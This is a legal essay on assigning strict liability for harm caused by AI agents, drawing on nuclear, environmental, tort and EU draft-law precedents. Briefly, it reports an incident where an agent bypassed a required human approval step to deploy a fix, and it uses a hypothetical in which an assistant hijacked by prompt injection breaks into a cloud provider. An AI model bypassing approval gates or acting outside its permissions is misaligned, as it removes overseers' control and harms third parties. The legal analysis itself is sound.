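A single operator helps victims only if somebody will insure it, and in late 2025 large insurers were seeking to exclude AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. Berkley's exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time.

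Some specialists instead began to insure AI risks. In spring 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, offered insurance together with audits of the agents it covered. Model developers found it harder to buy enough cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to 300 million dollars in cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the figure was lower.

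Nuclear insurers also excluded radiation from ordinary policies, but they offered replacement cover. The Congressional Research Service notes that all American property and liability policies still exclude it. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers American plants, describes its main policy as fitting closely with the standard nuclear exclusion. If AI exclusions spread before comparable cover exists, a firm could lose its existing protection without a replacement.

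Another difference is that a reactor accident happens at one site, while the other reactors keep running and their owners can contribute to compensation. One faulty model update could make thousands of agents misbehave on the same day. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by one provider's mistake. If system providers were designated as operators, their separate insurance policies might all have to pay out together, because nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

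A second layer like Price-Anderson's could therefore fall on model developers. If one developer's model failed, the others would contribute after the event, so each would have a reason to monitor its competitors' safety. But with three companies contributing, rather than 95 reactors, each would owe five billion dollars to raise 15 billion.

The way the policies limit cover would also matter. In the 1950s governments wanted cover for each incident, so that a plant stayed insured after an accident, while insurers preferred one limit for each installation. American Nuclear Insurers' site policy still has a single lifetime limit, currently 500 million dollars. Under such a policy, one large data leak could use up an agent service's insurance and leave nothing for later victims unless the law required the operator to renew it.

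### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The commentary on the Paris Convention assumes that operators are in the best position to keep their plants safe. That is plausible for an electricity company, which can inspect the parts it buys and employs its own engineers. Company Y cannot inspect or retrain its model. The developer can, so exempting it from liability would remove a financial incentive to make the model safer.

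Nuclear lawyers have doubts about the exemption even in their own field. *Channelling* is now nearly universal, and *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator* asks whether it is still sustainable or whether nuclear architects and engineers should be liable too. The treaties let an operator reserve a right of recourse by contract, which could restore part of the incentive. An electricity company that buys a reactor for billions may be able to insist on such a clause. Y probably could not insist on one, because Y buys access to a model on standard terms from one of a few developers.

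Designation also needs a licensing system, because an authority can only name an operator it knows about. Nuclear plants already need a licence for safety reasons, so the liability rule adds little work. AI agents have no equivalent system. Licensing every business that creates an agent from a template would be a huge task, but licensing only large services would miss small ones with dangerous permissions.

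The treaties exclude lesser risks. Radioactive isotopes ready for medical or industrial use fall outside the Paris Convention once they leave the plant, because ordinary insurers cover them and a catastrophe is unlikely. A statute on agents could likewise leave restaurant bookings to ordinary law. But a general-purpose agent has no fixed category of risk, as in Alice's case, where the break-in began with a simple booking.

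An agent also has no physical site. A fence marks a plant's boundary, and fuel shipped between countries travels with a certificate naming the liable operator and its insurance. An agent may call another company's agent, which then uses a third company's tool. Unless every request carried a similar certificate, a victim could not tell whose service caused the damage.

### Designating an operator in the three deployments

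In deployment A, the authority would presumably license Y, which offers the assistant to the public. The people whose data leaked would claim against Y without proving anything about the model, and Y's insurer would pay. Alice would owe them nothing unless she had intended the harm. Designation works even better where one company is both developer and system provider, as with ChatGPT Agent, because the liable party can also retrain the model.

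Copying Article 6 word for word would go too far, though. It makes only the operator liable, so it would protect Z as well as the model developer, even if Z had neglected its security. It would also take away the claims that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives victims of defective software. The American method avoids both problems if the operator's insurance covers the developer but not outsiders such as Z.

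For the customer-facing agent in B, the software firm is the more practical choice, since one licence would cover the agents of all its business customers. A shopper whose refund went to a stranger would find the firm's name on the register. The company that runs the website would then have little reason to set the agent's permissions carefully, unless the software firm's contract required the company to repay losses caused by its settings. Such a clause is realistic here because the software firm writes the contract. Another solution is to adapt the Paris Convention's transport rule, which lets a carrier ask to take the operator's place if the operator agrees, the authority approves and the carrier has the required insurance. A large retailer with its own technical staff could take the software firm's place on the same conditions.

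Designation helps least in C, because the person who runs an agent at home has no licence and the authority has nobody to designate. The nuclear rules on material outside a plant support two different answers. Under those rules, a sending operator stays liable until another operator takes over. No licensed operator takes over a model that strangers download, so the developer who published the weights would remain liable for every copy. But if a published model is more like a finished isotope, it leaves the special regime, and victims must rely on negligence and product liability.

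Making the developer liable would give victims a defendant with money, at least where a large company released the model. It would also discourage developers from publishing models, because they could neither monitor the copies nor recall them. Developers could respond by publishing from a country without the rule, and people elsewhere could still easily download their models.

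## Whoever controls a polluting site or a dangerous activity

Nuclear regulators name the operator of a plant before it starts up. Nobody did this for the chemical dumps of the twentieth century, so when the United States began cleaning them up, its courts had to work out who had been in charge, sometimes decades later. Legislators who don't want to license AI agents could likewise wait until an agent has caused harm and let courts decide who controlled it.

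### The Superfund law and its circular definition

The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980, known as CERCLA or the Superfund law, determines who pays to clean up hazardous waste. The current owner and operator of a site are liable under the U.S. Code's *§ 9607. Liability*, and so is anyone who owned or operated the site when the waste was dumped. American courts treat this liability as strict, so a company must pay even if it followed the normal practice of its time.

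The U.S. Code's *§ 9601. Definitions* defines the operator of a site on land circularly, as any person "owning or operating such facility". In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court complained that this was a tautology and had to supply a meaning itself.

The judgment, which FindLaw reproduces, concerns a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. Ott Chemical began production there in 1957 and polluted the soil and groundwater. In 1965 CPC International, which later took the name Bestfoods, created a wholly owned subsidiary to buy the business. The subsidiary kept the old name and managers and continued polluting. Several of its officers and directors also held positions at CPC. CPC sold the subsidiary in 1972, and the buyer went bankrupt five years later. State officials then found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums on the land. In 1989 the federal government sued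 the former parent to recover clean-up costs, because both Ott companies were defunct.

The trial judge held CPC liable as an operator because it had owned all of the subsidiary, chosen its board and put its own people in senior jobs there. The appeal court reversed by seven votes to six. It thought a parent could be an operator only if it ran the plant in place of the subsidiary or as a partner in a joint venture. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both views.

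In the passage that Cannon and Michaels (2003) quote, the Court began with the ordinary meaning of "operator", someone who directs the workings of a facility, manages it or conducts its affairs. The Court then narrowed this for CERCLA, requiring that an operator "manage, direct, or conduct operations specifically related to pollution", meaning operations involving the leakage or disposal of hazardous waste, or decisions about complying with environmental rules.

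The trial judge should have examined CPC's relationship with the plant instead of its relationship with its subsidiary. A parent company is not normally liable for what its subsidiary does, and the Court found nothing in CERCLA that changed this. Any investor with a controlling stake would monitor a subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies. Having officers who worked for both companies was not enough to make CPC liable either, because courts presume that they act for the subsidiary when they do its work. If shares and directors were enough, there would be no need for the separate doctrine of piercing the corporate veil, which makes a parent pay when it has misused the subsidiary's legal separateness, most notably for fraud.

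CPC might still have been an operator because of one employee, G.R.D. Williams, its director of governmental and environmental affairs. Williams had no position at the subsidiary but issued directives on how it should answer regulators. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether his involvement went beyond the accepted norms of a parent's oversight "in degree and detail".

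### Customers, suppliers and designers

Many people influence how much a site pollutes without operating it. The Sixth Circuit's *MRP Properties Company, LLC v. United States* (2023) concerns twelve oil refineries during the Second World War. The federal government told the refineries what to make, limited their crude oil and rationed the steel they needed for repairs. Production changes created more waste and corroded the equipment, and the delayed repairs led to more leaks. Valero, whose group now owns the sites, argued that the government had therefore been an operator and should share the clean-up costs.

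The appeal court disagreed because the refineries had decided how to handle the waste and their own employees had burned, buried and monitored it. The court reasoned that customers often cause a manufacturer to reorganise its production without becoming operators. It distinguished customers from people who work with the waste every day and from those who make strategic decisions about it, for example by choosing a process that leads to spills.

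The judges contrasted several earlier cases. In one, the US Forest Service counted as an operator of a mine's waste dumps because it told the mine how to design them and where to put them. In another, General Electric had designed railway equipment that vented toxic chemicals when hot. It did not count as an operator because it sold the equipment and did not tell the railway what to do about the venting.

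According to SCOTUSblog's *MRP Properties Company, LLC v. United States*, Valero asked the Supreme Court to consider whether courts should count all the pollution-producing activities that somebody managed, or only waste disposal and compliance with regulations. For AI agents, the wider reading would matter most to model developers, whose training helps produce harmful behaviour that other firms decide how to contain.

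### Lenders who stay out of management

A bank that lends against a factory often holds a form of title to it. CERCLA exempts such lenders if they do not participate in management. According to ELR's summary of an early case, *United States v. Mirabile* (1985), a federal court held that secured creditors were liable only if they had controlled the "nuts-and-bolts" operation of the site.

Under the current statute, a lender does not participate in managing a site merely by having "the capacity to influence, or the unexercised right to control" it. While the borrower still has possession, a lender becomes an operator only by taking over environmental compliance decisions or by managing the site much as a plant manager would. Lenders may put environmental conditions in the loan contract, inspect the site, demand a clean-up and give advice to prevent a default. If the borrower defaults, the lender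 may take the property and sell it, provided it tries to sell at the earliest reasonable time.

Congress therefore listed precautions that do not create liability. Without such a list, a bank that inspected the drums would have risked liability that it could have avoided by staying away.

### Who directed the operations behind Alice's break-in?

To apply *Bestfoods* to an agent, a court would have to replace pollution in the test with the harm that occurred. In deployment A, the equivalent of handling waste would be deciding what the assistant could access, when it had to stop and ask, and what prevented it from breaking the law.

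Alice chose the goal, a place in the midnight class. Her position resembles that of the wartime government, which ordered aviation fuel but left the refineries to decide how to make it and what to do with the sludge. Her instruction to ask before doing anything sensitive complicates the comparison, because Williams also gave directions about the hazard itself. But it would be strange if being careful brought Alice closer to liability, and the refinery case suggests that it need not. Government inspectors there also looked for leaks and sometimes struggled to get managers to act on their recommendations, and the court did not treat them as operators. Alice likewise asked for a precaution she could not enforce.

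Y is the operator because it selected the tools, wrote the standing instructions and decided which actions the software would hold back for approval. Members of IMDA's working group pointed out that an agent's degree of autonomy can be a design choice, for example when a firm gives it a browser. The *Bestfoods* test requires a company to have managed the operations from which the leak came, but not to have intended the leak. A refinery therefore operates its tanks even if it never ordered a spill, and Y is the operator even if it never directed anyone to break into Z.

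The model developer can compare itself to General Electric, which designed the dangerous feature but left its handling to the customer. The comparison is weaker where the developer runs the model on its own servers, as in A, because its computers calculate every step the agent takes, whereas General Electric had sold its equipment. If the developer also screens requests for attempted hacking, it does part of the daily containment work itself. A court could still regard a filter that applies equally to thousands of customers as a general policy. I expect most courts would treat the developer as a supplier on these facts, but the case against it would be much stronger if its safety staff had helped Y design the approval points for this particular assistant.

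That would give developers a reason not to help. A legislator could avoid this with a list, like the one for lenders, of things a developer may do without becoming an operator, such as monitoring for misuse, demanding that Y fix a weakness and cutting off Y's access. But the party with the most influence over the agent's behaviour would then usually fall outside the definition.

An attacker who had hijacked the assistant would also be an operator. The Supreme Court remarked in *Bestfoods* that even a saboteur who sneaks into a plant at night to release its poisons is operating it.

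A test of actual control takes a long time to apply. The government sued CPC in 1989, and nine years later the Supreme Court still could not say whether CPC had operated the plant. The delay is tolerable under CERCLA because a public agency can clean up first and look for the operators afterwards. The people whose data leaked from Z would have no such agency to help them, and the companies they were suing would hold the evidence about who designed which safeguard.

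### "Decisive economic power" in European law

The European Union's *Directive 2004/35/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), known as the Environmental Liability Directive, covers damage to water, land, protected species and natural habitats. It makes operators strictly liable for a list of risky business activities. Operators of other business activities are liable only for damage to protected species and natural habitats, and only if they were at fault.

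Article 2(6) defines the operator as the person who "operates or controls the occupational activity". Where national law provides for it, the definition also covers a person who has been delegated "decisive economic power over the technical functioning" of the activity. It includes anyone who holds a permit for the activity, registers it or notifies the authorities of it.

The words about economic power can reach people upstream who never touch the site. In *Bestfoods*, supervising the budget was normal for an investor. Under the European wording, a parent that decides whether its subsidiary can afford a filter may have decisive power over how the plant works. But a country must choose to include that wording, and the power must have been delegated, whereas a parent company usually has its power because it owns the shares.

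In deployment A, this could also cover the model developer. Y has left the choice of each step to a model that the developer can alter, reprice or withdraw, which looks like a delegation of technical power. Whether that power is decisive would depend on how easily Y could change suppliers. HubSpot's agent builder runs only on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's influence over it is hard to deny. If Y could switch to a competitor's model within a week, the current developer would have a better defence. The rule would therefore fall most heavily on developers whose customers cannot easily switch, and those customers are also the least able to insist on a safer model.

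The Directive is a weaker precedent for compensation than for defining the operator, because it gives private parties no right to compensation. EEB (2025), a network of European environmental organisations, describes the Directive's approach as administrative, because public authorities assess the damage and agree with those responsible on how to restore it. National law still governs personal injury, property damage and economic loss. A statute on agents that used the phrase "decisive economic power" in private lawsuits would require victims to interpret it themselves, which the Directive does not.

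Member states may also excuse an operator who was not at fault if nobody could have known at the time that damage was possible. Y and the developer would both raise this defence after a break-in that began with a class booking, so a legislator who wanted strict liability would have to omit it. The Directive's duty to prevent harm would be more useful. Operators must act without delay when there is an imminent threat of damage, and only Y and the developer could have had anyone awake at midnight to do so.

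### Is a misbehaving agent like an escape?

The common law has its own rule for dangerous things, from *Rylands v Fletcher*, a case about a burst reservoir. IMDA's working group disagreed about whether an agent's unexpected behaviour resembles an escape, and about whether agents belong among the inherently dangerous activities to which strict liability has traditionally applied.

An incident the group discussed supports the analogy. An agent had fixed a bug in a company's software and was trying to deploy the fix, which required approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval step. The company had chosen to rely on that step, much as a reservoir's owner relies on its wall. The analogy is weaker in another respect, because water in a reservoir can always flood a mine, whereas the same agent may be harmless with access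 to a calendar and dangerous with access to a payment system.

The legal details fit less well, because the rule applies to things that a person keeps on land and that then leave it. In *Read v J. Lyons & Co* (1947), an inspector injured by an explosion inside a munitions factory lost her claim because nothing had escaped from the premises. Alice's assistant never left Y's servers. It only sent requests from them, and the servers may be in someone else's building. A statute would have to replace land with a computer system and define what counts as an escape.

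It could define an escape as any breach of the agent's instructions, but then the strangers' rights would depend on what Alice typed. An agent that bought something without asking would have escaped only if she had told it to ask. Entry into someone else's system without permission is a better definition, because the boundary belongs to the victim and Z's logs would show the breach. That definition would not cover an agent that sends money to the wrong account through a system it is allowed to use.

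The analogy can also apply to Z, because the strangers were harmed by the escape of their own personal data, which Z had collected and stored. The American legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Reservoirs of Danger* (2007) that the law should treat large databases of personal information much like the reservoir in *Rylands v Fletcher*. Z could argue that a stranger caused the escape, a defence English law accepts if the defendant could not control that stranger.

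English courts have also brought foreseeability back into the rule. In December 1993 the House of Lords rejected a claim against a tannery whose solvent had seeped into a water company's borehole, because nobody could have foreseen that type of damage when the spills happened. Y would make the same argument about the break-in. Australia's High Court went further in 1994 and absorbed the rule into negligence.

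### Training, offering or using

In American law, strict liability for a dangerous activity falls on whoever carries it on, even if nothing escapes from their land. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarizes the common law in its Restatements. Under its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an "actor who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity" is strictly liable for the resulting physical harm. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. Driving kills far more people but doesn't qualify, because it is in common usage.

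The requirement that the activity be risky even with reasonable care fits Alice's case, in which everyone may have been careful. The other two conditions are harder to meet, because identity theft is not physical harm and agents may soon be too common for the rule to cover them. A legislator could drop both but would still have to say which activity is the dangerous one, because that determines who carries it on.

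| Activity | A: Alice's hosted assistant | B: a company's customer-facing agent | C: a self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | The model developer | The model developer | The developer who published the weights |
| Offering the agent | Y | The software firm | Nobody, or whoever distributes the agent software |
| Using the agent | Alice | The company, or its customer for a single request | The user |

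Courts have usually looked for the activity closest to the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and the railway company sued the manufacturer that had shipped it. Judge Posner rejected strict liability, partly because the law asks whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, not whether a substance is, so making a dangerous chemical does not make a company liable without fault for every later accident with it. American courts have also tended to refuse strict liability for selling handguns, because the danger arises when somebody fires one. By that logic, training a model is not the relevant activity, although law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous.

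One reason to treat agents differently from chemicals and guns is that the person who fires a gun decides where to point it, whereas Alice did not choose the break-in. If the person closest to the harm made no dangerous choice, the search for the operator has to extend at least to whoever supplied a system that could make one.

The size of the risk also points to Y. Suppose one task in a million ends in a serious intrusion. If Alice gives the assistant a thousand tasks a year, she has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an intrusion that year, and nobody would call her use abnormally dangerous. If Y has a hundred thousand such customers, it runs a hundred million tasks a year and should expect about a hundred intrusions. Y can measure that risk and set its prices accordingly. The same arithmetic applies to the model developer, whose model may serve many firms like Y, so the size of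 the risk alone does not settle the choice between Y and the developer.

IMDA's group considered a compromise that would apply strict liability only to specific high-risk uses or only to dealings between businesses and consumers. It also mentioned limiting liability to harm one or two "hops" from the agent. Z, the cloud company, is probably one hop away and the people whose files it stored are two, so under a one-hop limit Z would be compensated but the victims of identity theft would not.

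### The website agent and the home user

Under the control tests, the operator in deployment B is whoever managed the step that went wrong. If the agent paid a refund into a stranger's account, a court applying *Bestfoods* would ask who set the refund limit and who decided how the agent should check account details. The company may have done one and the software firm the other. Under CERCLA, one site can have several operators. When the manufacturers GenCorp and Olin built a plant together and GenCorp's senior managers decided how to dispose of the plant's toxic waste, GenCorp was an operator too. Both firms in B could therefore be liable, and if the statute made them jointly and severally liable, the customer could sue either for the full loss. The customer should not have to prove who chose which setting, since only the two firms would know.

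Copying either environmental law literally would leave deployment C without an operator. CERCLA's definition of a facility excludes "any consumer product in consumer use", and the European definition covers only activities carried out in the course of business. Both exclusions make sense for pollution, because a household does little damage compared with a factory. But a self-hosted agent with full access to its user's computer can break into the same servers as a company's agent.

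Without these exclusions, the home user is clearly the operator under *Bestfoods*, because nobody else decides what the agent may reach. Under a version of *Rylands* adapted to computer systems, the user also keeps the dangerous thing. The developer who published the weights is in General Electric's position, and so are the maintainers of the free agent software, even if its default settings give the agent broad access to the device. The Directive's preamble suggests a different division of liability. When several parties have caused the damage, countries may take into account that a product's users might not be responsible on the same terms as its producers. A statute on agents could likewise give the developer or the software's maintainers a share of the liability, provided a court could identify them.

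This result could change if the maintainers send automatic updates to every home copy. They would then regain some control over what the agents can do, and a court might see them as directing how the risk is contained. A rule that made them operators because they send updates would discourage them from fixing security flaws. CERCLA lets a lender help with a clean-up without becoming liable as an operator, and a statute on agents would need similar protection for people who repair software they no longer control.

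## The European Parliament's frontend and backend operators

In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed a strict liability law specifically for AI, which names two kinds of operator. The frontend operator uses an AI system and benefits from it, and the backend operator keeps shaping and supporting the system from a distance. The backend category matters most for agents, because a firm that runs or updates a model can influence an agent more than its user can, yet the law on polluting sites often treats such a firm as a mere supplier.

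The proposal never became law. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) calls it the only legislative text to adopt the experts' recommendation to hold the operator strictly liable.

### From the keeper to the operator

Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, developed the terms "frontend operator" and "backend operator" as a member of a group that advised the European Commission, according to the University of Vienna's *JURI recommendations on liability regime for AI adopt concept of ‘frontend operator’* (2020). In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies discussed at length whether strict liability should fall on a technology's owner, user or keeper, or on its producer.

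The experts disagreed about who should be liable for accidents involving self-driving cars. Human error has caused the vast majority of accidents so far, but malfunctions will cause most of them in future, and the producer can prevent malfunctions most cheaply. Yet the owner or keeper decides when, where and why the car drives, and benefits from the journey. Owners would bear the cost even if producers were liable, because producers would add their insurance premiums to the price of the car.

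The experts found the concepts of owner, user and keeper unhelpful and preferred the "more neutral and flexible" concept of the operator. They defined the operator as the person who controls the risk connected with operating the technology and benefits from its operation. The German test for the keeper of a car also combines benefit and power, but the experts gave control a wider meaning. Someone who switches a system on has some control, and someone who sets a robot's next task has more. As systems become more autonomous, these acts matter less, and continuous updates to the algorithms may matter more.

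One system can therefore have two operators. In the experts' example, the frontend operator is a private owner who takes a self-driving car shopping or on business trips. The backend operator is the firm that supplies the car's navigation service, updates its maps and software, and decides when it needs maintenance. The firm also benefits, through data, regular fees, or a purchase price that reflects years of expected use.

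Where there are two operators, the experts wanted strict liability to fall on the one with more control over the risk, rather than the one who benefits more, because benefit is often very difficult to quantify. They thought the frontend operator would often have more control, but that this could change as technology depends more on backend services. To avoid uncertainty, they advised legislators to specify in advance which operator is liable. For highly automated cars, the law could hold liable the provider who enters the car in a national register.

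The experts recommended strict liability mainly for vehicles, drones and other objects above a certain weight and speed that could hurt people in public places. They thought it unsuitable for most smart home devices, and possibly for surgical robots, because the patients already have contractual protection. An assistant like Alice's has no weight or speed and causes mostly financial loss, which strict liability in Europe typically does not cover. Her case fits the experts' definition of the operator better than it fits their list of dangerous technologies.

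### The Parliament's draft regulation

The European Parliament cannot introduce legislation, but it can ask the Commission to do so and attach a draft. It did this on 20 October 2020 in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*. An earlier version called the liable person the "deployer". Parltrack's *81 Amendments of Javier NART related to 2020/2014(INL)* shows amendments by Nart, a Spanish member, that replace that word with "operator".

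Article 3 defines the frontend operator as any person or company that "exercises a degree of control over a risk" connected with the AI system's operation and functioning, and benefits from its operation. The backend operator is whoever continuously "defines the features of the technology" and supplies data and essential technical support. Under the draft, this role also gives the backend operator some control over the risk.

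Control is any action by an operator that "influences the operation of an AI-system" and so changes how far third parties are exposed to its risks. This includes determining the input, output or results and changing particular functions or processes. The definition is partly circular, much like the American one for polluting sites, because it defines an operator as someone with control, and control as something an operator does.

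Recital 10, in the draft's preamble, justifies operators' liability on the ground that they control a risk much as a car's owner does. The frontend operator generally appears to be the person who "primarily" decides on the use of the system, according to the recital, but the backend operator may have more control over the risk. Under Recital 11, users are strictly liable only if they also qualify as operators. Other users may be liable under ordinary law if they contributed to the harm intentionally or through gross negligence.

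The draft then treats systems differently according to their risk. Under Article 4, the operator of a high-risk system is strictly liable for harm the system causes, even if the operator was careful or the system acted autonomously. Only force majeure is a defence. Both frontend and backend operators must carry insurance.

Article 8 covers all other AI systems. Their operators are liable only if they were at fault, but the court presumes fault. To rebut the presumption, an operator can show that the system was activated without their knowledge despite all reasonable precautions. Otherwise the operator must prove that they selected the system carefully, set it up properly, monitored it and regularly installed every available update. The wording seems to require all four, even if a missing update had nothing to do with the accident.

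Article 8 also requires the operator to pay for harm caused by a third party who modified how the system worked, if that third party cannot be found or cannot pay. The attacker in a prompt injection is usually anonymous, so the operator of a hijacked agent would often have to compensate the victim. This is harsher than the German rule on stolen cars, because even a careful operator would have to pay.

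### Compensation and recourse after Alice's break-in

Suppose the law lists Alice's assistant as a high-risk system and all the losses qualify for compensation. Z, the cloud company, loses 600,000 euros through the prolonged outage. Forty people whose documents became public each lose 20,000 euros to identity thieves. The losses total 1.4 million euros.

Article 5 limits compensation to two million euros for death and injury, and to one million for property damage and for "significant immaterial harm" that causes a verifiable economic loss. If several people's claims from the same operation of the same system exceed the limit, Article 5 reduces them all in proportion. For example, if claims under the one-million limit total 1.4 million euros, each victim receives 1,000,000 ÷ 1,400,000 of the loss, or about 71 percent.

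| | Loss (euros) | Compensation (euros) | Uncompensated (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 600,000 | 428,571 | 171,429 |
| Each of the 40 people | 20,000 | 14,286 | 5,714 |
| All victims together | 1,400,000 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |

If 4,000 people had lost 20,000 euros each, they would have received about 248 euros each. Recital 16 justifies a low ceiling because the regulation concerns harm to one person from one operation, but Article 5 divides the same ceiling among all the victims. This is a serious flaw when one system can expose thousands of customers' files at once. The victims' lawyers would probably argue that opening each customer's file was a separate operation, because each would then have its own limit. People whose files leaked but who lost no money would get nothing under this regime.

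The one million euros may come from any operator, because Article 11 makes all operators of a system jointly and severally liable. In the experts' report, by contrast, only the operator with more control was strictly liable. The Parliament uses the degree of control only afterwards, to divide the cost between the operators. An operator can seek recourse once the victims have received everything the regulation entitles them to, which in the example is 71 percent of their losses.

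Suppose a court treats company Y, which runs the assistant, as the backend operator with 70 percent of the control, and Alice as the frontend operator with 30 percent. Y pays the victims one million euros and can recover 300,000 from Alice. If she can pay only 50,000, Y bears the shortfall under Article 12 and ends up paying 950,000.

If Y is insolvent, the victims can claim the full million from Alice. She would then have a claim for 700,000 euros against a company that cannot pay. If the model developer were a third operator, it would have to help cover Y's share, though Article 12 does not specify how the remaining operators should divide it. Compulsory insurance should make such cases rarer, because each operator must have cover that matches the regulation's limits.

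If Z was itself careless about security, Article 10 would reduce Z's own claim but not the claims of the forty customers, who were not responsible for Z.

### Does Alice count as a frontend operator?

Under a literal reading of Article 3, Alice is an operator. She determined the input by asking for a place in the class, and she would have benefited from getting one. The definition covers any natural person and has no exception for private use. The experts' broad idea of control, which includes merely switching a system on, supports the same conclusion.

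This is hard to reconcile with Recital 11, which assumes that some users are not operators. If typing a request and benefiting from the result were enough to make someone an operator, almost every user would be one. The shopper in deployment B, who asks a company's website agent for a refund, would be strictly liable if the agent refunded the wrong person.

Recital 10 helps by describing the frontend operator as the person who "primarily" decides on the use of the system. In deployment B that is clearly the company, which put the agent on its website and decided what it should do there, while the shopper only made a request. The description is less helpful in deployment A. Alice decided to use the assistant at midnight to get into a class, but Y decided that the assistant could be used for such tasks at all and what it could do to complete them.

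If Alice is an operator, she gains duties and loses rights. Article 3 excludes operators from the definition of an "affected person", so she could not claim under the regulation if the break-in exposed her own card details. She would also have to insure her use of the assistant. Even if the law did not list the assistant as high-risk, Article 8 would presume that she was at fault, and she could not easily prove that she had monitored it while she slept. Recital 18 would let a court expect less of a consumer than of a business, but it would not remove the presumption.

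Under the experts' rule it would hardly matter whether Alice is a frontend operator, because Y had more control and would be strictly liable alone. Under joint liability it matters far more, because as a frontend operator she would owe 300,000 euros in the example above, and possibly the whole million. Unlike the car owner to whom the Parliament compares operators, a subscriber to an assistant has no compulsory insurance, and most people don't understand the assistant's dangers as they do a car's.

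If a legislator excluded private users, as European environmental law does by covering only business activities, deployment C, the self-hosted agent, would have no operator. The person running it chooses the model, tools and permissions, and so controls far more than Alice does. A better rule would exclude only consumers who use a service that a company runs for them, so someone who runs an agent on their own machine would remain a frontend operator.

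### When the backend operator is also the producer

Y seems to be the backend operator because it continuously decides what the assistant can do and runs the service that Alice depends on. But Article 3 counts a backend operator as an operator only if European product liability law does not already cover its liability. Under Article 11, a backend operator who is also a producer is subject to the Product Liability Directive instead of the new regulation.

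In 2020 this exception seemed less far-reaching because lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. The revised Directive (2024/2853) covers software, including AI systems that customers use through the cloud, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Y and the software firm in deployment B would both normally count as manufacturers. A model developer could also be liable if its defective model is a component of another firm's product.

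The Parliament contributed to this result by asking, in the same resolution, for a revised Product Liability Directive that treated backend operators as producers. Combined with Articles 3 and 11, that change would remove almost every commercial backend operator from the strict liability regime. Zech observes in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability* that the draft does not conclusively clarify manufacturers' responsibility.

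If Alice is the frontend operator and Y is both a backend operator and a producer, Y falls outside the regulation, and the model developer probably does too. Alice would then be the only person strictly liable under it. Victims could still sue Y under the revised Directive, but they would have to prove a defect unless the court presumed one, which the Directive allows in some circumstances.

More importantly, the revised Directive does not cover most of the losses in the example. It compensates only individuals, so Z has no claim. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and the destruction or corruption of data they do not use professionally. This excludes money lost to identity thieves, which is a purely financial loss, and the leak itself, which does not destroy or corrupt data. The victims would therefore have strict liability claims for a million euros against Alice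 and probably none against Y under the Directive.

A court might avoid this by reading Article 3 more narrowly. The article excludes a backend operator whose "liability" the Directive already covers, and "liability" there could mean liability for the particular loss. Y would then remain an operator for Z's outage and the stolen money. But Article 11 depends on whether the backend operator qualifies as a producer, whatever kind of loss the victim suffered, and that wording favours excluding Y altogether.

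Y could also count as a frontend operator, since it controls a risk and earns money from the assistant, and the definition requires nothing more. That would change the result, because the regulation takes priority over the Directive when a frontend operator is also the producer. It also takes priority when a system's only operator is its producer.

For example, OpenAI is both the model developer and the system provider of ChatGPT Agent. If the user is not an operator, OpenAI is the only operator and is strictly liable. If the user is the frontend operator, OpenAI can argue that it is a backend operator and that only product liability applies to it. OpenAI would therefore have an interest in showing that its customer was an operator, even though this would not make the service less dangerous.

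The simplest solution would be to delete the exclusion and let victims rely on either law. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies had recommended that fault liability, strict liability for risks and product liability should continue to coexist. Courts would only have to ensure that nobody was compensated twice for the same loss.

### A list of high-risk systems

Strict liability under Article 4 depends on an annex that would list all high-risk systems and the critical sectors in which people use them. The draft defines high risk as a significant potential to cause harm "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". How significant that potential is depends on the severity and likelihood of harm, how autonomously the system decides, and how and where people use it.

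An early draft that the European Parliament (2020) published that spring included such a list, covering drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, robots and cleaning devices for public places. The adopted resolution left the annex empty for the Commission to fill. Apart from the traffic management systems, everything on the early list was a machine that moves around.

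For machines of that kind, a list gives firms and insurers advance notice. Bertolini argues that such a list might have offered more certainty than the EU's AI Act, whose test for high-risk systems requires complicated assessments and lets a provider document why its system does not qualify. A court applying the Parliament's rule would only need to check whether the annex listed the system.

That would be much harder for a general-purpose agent, because its sector changes with its task. The same assistant might book a class one evening and reschedule a hospital appointment the next morning. If the annex listed "agents in healthcare", the assistant would be high-risk only during the hospital task. But the break-in began with a class booking, which legislators are unlikely to consider critical.

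A list based on what agents can access would work better. The annex could include any agent that can make payments or log in to other people's systems without approval for each step. Y could tell before release whether the assistant was on the list, and its classification would not depend on what Alice asked it to do. The list would also include many harmless shopping agents, but their low risk should eventually lead to lower premiums.

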